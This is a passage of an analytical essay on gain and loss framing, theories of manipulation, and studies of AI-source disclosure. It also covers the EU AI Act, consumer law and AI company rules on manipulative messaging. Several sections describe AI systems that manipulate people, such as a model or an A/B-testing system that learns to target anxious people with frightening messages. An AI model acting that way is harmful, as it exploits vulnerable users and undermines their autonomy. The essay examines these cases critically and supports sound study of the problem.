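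This answer assumes that both choices are equally manipulative, but whether they are depends on what manipulation is. The encyclopedia describes Michael Klenk's account, in which manipulators don't care whether their method shows people good reasons to act. A doctor who picks the clearer wording has used a frame without manipulating anyone. Even though the frame may be unavoidable, people can avoid choosing it to exploit a weakness. Senders of persuasive messages also have more freedom than the doctor, since they can usually describe both outcomes or send nothing.

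A second defence is that both frames are true. Director argues that framing can't deceive people when the two descriptions are logically equivalent, because neither contains information that the other lacks. Yeo challenges this in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, with evidence that survival and death rates can imply different numbers. For example, one patient might take "90% survive" to mean at least 90%, while another might take "10% die" to mean at least 10%. The first expects a death rate of 10% or less and the second expects 10% or more, although the doctor has told both the truth.

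The defence is even weaker for persuasive messages, because the gain-framed and loss-framed versions make separate claims, as the sunscreen example showed. The clinic has to check that skipping the vaccine raises the risk for the patients it texts.

### Can people consent to a choice that depends on the wording?

Consent is supposed to let people run their own lives, so it is troubling if a patient would agree to an operation under one description and refuse it under another. Director thinks the consent is still valid and compares it to buying furniture. A salesman truthfully tells a customer that 90% of his couches last over five years, because he knows that mentioning the other 10% would put the customer off. Few people would say the customer hadn't consented, and anyone who did would have to say the same about meals ordered from a cleverly worded menu.

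Doctors, unlike most salespeople, have a duty to act for the other person's benefit. On Director's view, a doctor who uses an attractive frame to sell a patient a needless procedure acts wrongly because he fails in that duty, not because the patient's consent is invalid.

Other philosophers disagree. According to Director, Hanna believes framing does undermine consent, and concludes that we should doubt how important consent is. Chwang (2016), in *Consent's Been Framed*, takes a middle position: framing, like ignorance, sometimes threatens consent, and the solution in both cases is to remove the problem. Director doubts that this is possible, because there is little evidence that teaching people about biases cures them, and giving both the gain and the loss figures introduces an order effect.

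Fuller wording is worth using even if it is an imperfect remedy. It can change the effect of a frame, as it does in the disease problem, and a doctor can easily say that 90 patients in 100 survive and 10 die.

Few people's decisions seem to depend on how a persuasive message is framed, unless readers differ a lot in how they respond to the frame. A sender who learns which frame sways which people, and uses that against them, is harder to defend than the furniture salesman.

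### What makes an influence manipulative?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, each of which has trouble with some cases.

| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | It works without the person's conscious or rational deliberation | Graphic warnings about smoking work on feelings but don't seem manipulative |
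| Trickery | It leads the person into a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or misplaced attention | Nagging and peer pressure need no trick |
| Pressure | It makes refusing costly, but not so costly that it amounts to coercion | Misdirection can work without any pressure |

Some philosophers define manipulation as a combination of trickery and pressure, and others doubt that any definition can cover every case. Writers on AI often define it more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. By this definition, the shop's lie about its stock is manipulation, but a chatbot that frightens people with the truth isn't manipulating them.

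El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, offer a broader definition for AI systems. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
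3. It is likely to undermine the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

They list "reference-point framing", which describes outcomes as gains or losses, among the techniques a model could use to manipulate people. They rank its group of techniques fifth of six for risk, below deception and fearmongering and above only personalisation. But they explain it in terms of risky choice framing, not the choice between "if you do" and "if you don't". An ordinary gain-framed or loss-framed message is unlikely to meet the third condition, because the frame barely changes what most readers decide.

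El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up believing or doing, while process harm is damage to the person's ability to decide for themselves. Honest arguments for a healthier diet could contribute to an eating disorder, which is an outcome harm without a process harm. A chatbot that used invented statistics to frighten someone into a useful check-up would cause process harm without outcome harm.

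### Testing the three messages

The clinic's reminder isn't manipulative if it is true. Patients can understand the claim, weigh it and choose to ignore it, and some concern about a real risk of going to hospital is reasonable. The clinic also chose older patients because their age affects how much they could benefit from the vaccine.

The reminder leaves out the numbers. "More likely" could mean a rise from one patient in 1,000 to two, or from one in 20 to two. A text message can't include everything, but the sender shouldn't leave out a fact that would change many readers' decisions, and a link to the numbers takes little space. El-Sayed and colleagues list such selective reporting, or cherry-picking, alongside framing. Cherry-picking is usually the more serious problem because it affects what readers know as well as how the information comes across.

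There is still a reason to prefer the gain frame. In the large COVID-19 trial, the loss frame made people more anxious and had almost no effect on their intentions. If the same is true of flu vaccines, the loss-framed reminder would upset some patients with little effect on their intentions. That would make it slightly worse than the gain-framed reminder, but not manipulative.

The insurer's message is harder to judge because it may also be true, and the customer may need life insurance. The problem is that she got this version because she is anxious. Her anxiety makes her easier to frighten but doesn't change how much her children would need the money. El-Sayed and colleagues give almost the same example, of a model that identifies highly neurotic people and targets them with frightening messages. On the trickery account, the message is manipulative if it makes her more afraid than the risk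 justifies. On Klenk's account, it is manipulative if the insurer doesn't care whether her fear reflects a good reason to buy.

This case also shows a problem with matching frames to people. The usual prediction is that loss frames work best on people who are sensitive to threats, so a sender who acts on it will send the most alarming messages to the people who suffer most from them. Knowing that a customer is anxious is a good reason to choose the gentler wording.

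Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that people can reason well while someone nudges them, so a defender of the insurer might say that the customer still made up her own mind. But Parmer has a separate worry, that the designer of a nudge can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designer's own ends. If the insurer's policy is poor value, the customer's careful thinking about her children leads her to buy it anyway.

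Who benefits from a message matters, but it doesn't settle whether the message is manipulative. Most philosophers think it can be wrong to manipulate people even for their own good, though a large enough benefit may justify it. A clinic that told healthy 30-year-olds they would probably die without a flu vaccine would be manipulating them, even if they were all better off vaccinated.

The shop's message is the easiest to judge because it is a lie, and its framing matters little. A gain-framed version, "Order tonight and you'll get one of the last two," would be just as dishonest.

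### What if nobody chose the frame?

A system that tests many variants and keeps whichever sells best to each customer might learn to send frightening messages to anxious people, even though nobody asked it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses such an algorithm and sets out several possible views. Manipulation may not require intent, software may manipulate only in a looser sense, or the system may be manipulative because its designers didn't take enough care to prevent this.

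The last view is the most useful in practice because the sender can act on it. The insurer can check which customers receive the loss frame and whether they are unusually anxious. Checking each message separately won't reveal the problem, because the insurer's sentence is a plausible statement about life insurance. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest training software to detect manipulative text, but it would miss the problem for the same reason if it read only that sentence.

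### Does disclosure protect people?

If manipulation works by being hidden, telling people about it should help. But most studies have tested labels that identify a message as AI-written, which don't explain why readers got a particular frame. The studies have also mostly measured trust or ratings, and someone can trust a message less and still do what it recommends.

Lim and Schmälzle (2024), in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, tested whether labeling the source of anti-vaping messages affects how people rate them. In the first of two studies, 142 young adults read 15 messages from the language model Bloom and 15 tweets by people, and rated out of 5 how much each one put them off vaping. About half of the participants saw accurate labels saying whether AI or a human had written each message.

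| Messages | No labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 4.31 | 4.23 |
| Written by people | 4.18 | 4.21 |

The labels reduced the AI messages' lead from 0.13 points to 0.02. That change was statistically significant, but the fall in the AI messages' ratings and the rise in the human messages' ratings were not significant individually. The labels made no significant difference when participants ranked all 30 messages from best to worst. In the second study, labels made people with moderately negative attitudes to AI less likely to prefer the AI messages. Lim and Schmälzle describe the overall result as a slight bias against AI.

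*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, reports a larger experiment, run in December 2024 with 1,500 Americans. Everyone saw four real social media posts from the CDC, on antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, no AI had helped write them. Some participants saw a label saying AI had generated or edited the posts, some saw a denial that AI was involved, and some saw no mention of AI. A final group was told only afterwards that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to say so.

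| Outcome | Label shown with the posts | AI use revealed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the posts (out of 7) | 0.18 lower | Not tested, because people rated the posts before the revelation |
| Trust in the CDC (out of 7) | Little or no change | About 0.5 lower than with an early label |
| Learning from the posts | Slightly lower | No sign of a loss, because the quiz came before the revelation |
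| Clicks for more information | No clear change | No clear change |

Early disclosure therefore made the message somewhat less credible, and late disclosure reduced trust in the CDC more. But in the late version people also learned that the CDC had concealed something, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing. An agency that volunteered the information a week later might lose less trust.

The effect on learning was smaller than Long and colleagues suggest. They report that people who saw the label knew 17% less of the content, but their estimate comes from a logistic regression, so the 17% is a fall in the odds of a correct answer. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly overall. A 17% fall in the odds would lower that score to about 76%, a drop of roughly a quarter of a question out of eight.

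The result for clicks is also weak evidence that disclosure made no difference to behaviour. People clicked an average of only 0.31 of the four links, and the estimate is so imprecise that the label could have halved or doubled the odds of a click.

Neither study measured attitudes before and after reading, or any change in health behaviour, so they can't show whether labels make messages less persuasive. Other experiments suggest the effect of labels may be small. Telling people that AI had tailored an advertisement to their personality didn't clearly change how well the tailoring worked, and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly change which books people chose.

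To protect people, a label should weaken misleading messages more than honest ones. A label that reduces trust in everything a model writes doesn't do this very well. In the CDC experiment, the label made accurate health advice seem less credible. Researchers could test labels by showing people accurate and misleading messages, with and without them, and measuring what people believe or do afterwards. They could also test a more specific disclosure, though few companies would volunteer one, such as "We chose this wording because you seem worried about your family."

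### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of those bans. It added bans concerning sexual images and child abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

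Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), has four parts:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
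4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies only if the system also materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. According to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, the penalty for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

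The European Commission explained how it reads these bans in guidelines announced in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. The law firm Freshfields summarises an example of a purposefully manipulative technique, in which a system uses background sounds or images to make users more anxious and so influence their behaviour. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the guidelines do not treat personalised advertising as inherently manipulative.

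The ban covers effects as well as objectives, despite its use of the word "purposefully", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that it applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. Freshfields adds that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban under certain conditions. An insurer whose software learned, without instructions, to frighten anxious customers therefore couldn't count on its good intentions as a defence.

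The clinic's reminder clearly falls outside both bans. It uses no deceptive technique, leaves patients able to make an informed decision, and encourages something likely to benefit them.

The insurer's message is probably lawful under the act if the policy is reasonable. Deliberately raising someone's anxiety resembles the Commission's example, but buying sensible insurance isn't significant harm. The case against the insurer would be stronger if the policy were nearly worthless and buying it left the customer unable to pay her rent. The second ban might apply if she has an anxiety disorder that counts as a disability, but an anxious temperament alone probably wouldn't be enough.

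The shop's invented scarcity is a deceptive technique, but the act would not ban it if the only result was that someone bought a lamp they didn't need, because the act requires significant harm. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* left out that requirement when it reported that websites may not use AI to trick users into spending money.

### Consumer law

Consumer law is much more likely to apply to a dishonest sales message, because it applies whether or not AI wrote the message and doesn't set such a high threshold for harm. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* lists several EU laws that deal with manipulative design. The most relevant is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers what businesses say to consumers.

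The directive prohibits misleading claims about whether a product is available, if they are likely to affect a purchase. It also blacklists some practices as always unfair. One is rushing people into a decision by falsely saying that an offer will last only a very limited time. Another is making a materially inaccurate claim about the danger to consumers or their families if they don't buy the product, which is a false loss frame. The shop's message therefore breaks the rules whatever the lamp costs.

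It is less clear whether the insurer's message would break the directive. The directive gives extra protection to groups that are especially vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, if the business could foresee that vulnerability. But a regulator would have to show that the sentence was misleading even though it was true, or that the insurer put undue pressure on the customer. The clinic's reminder would normally fall outside the directive because the clinic isn't using it to sell anything.

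Two other EU laws add few limits on framing. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users, but Osborne Clarke calls its additional reach quite limited. The EU's audiovisual law bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications, but a loss frame isn't subliminal because readers can see it. In the United States, federal law bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices, which would cover false claims of scarcity but not an honest warning.

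### The code of practice and company policies

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models should always assess. The risk is that a model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A single leaflet wouldn't pose this risk, whatever its frame, but an automated campaign that matched frightening messages to millions of people might.

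In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which is its policy on severe risks. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks under its own framework for severe harm. It said it would address persuasion through other rules, including limits on political campaigning.

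Rules for model behaviour come closer to covering ordinary messages. Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not use psychological manipulation, hidden facts or selective emphasis to steer users towards the model's own agenda. This gives little guidance on a persuasive leaflet that a user has asked for, since the agenda is the user's.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude may appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses. It also says that a business using Claude can't direct it to manipulate users against their own interests, such as by creating false urgency or exploiting emotions. These rules would allow a truthful loss-framed message about flu. But they are instructions to a model, and a customer who receives a manipulative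 message can't enforce them as she could a law.

| Message | AI Act, Article 5 | EU consumer law | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful vaccine reminder, in either frame | Allowed | Normally doesn't apply | Allowed |
| True loss frame aimed at an anxious customer | Banned only if significant harm is likely and the other conditions hold | Unclear | Ruled out if it exploits her anxiety against her interests |
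| Invented scarcity | Banned only if significant harm is likely and the other conditions hold | Banned | Ruled out |

The law protects the anxious customer least, relative to what is wrong with the message. Every sentence she reads may be true and the policy may be worth having, so she may have no lie or serious loss to point to. The evidence that the insurer exploited her anxiety would be in the data it used to decide who got which frame, so a regulator who saw only the message could easily miss it.
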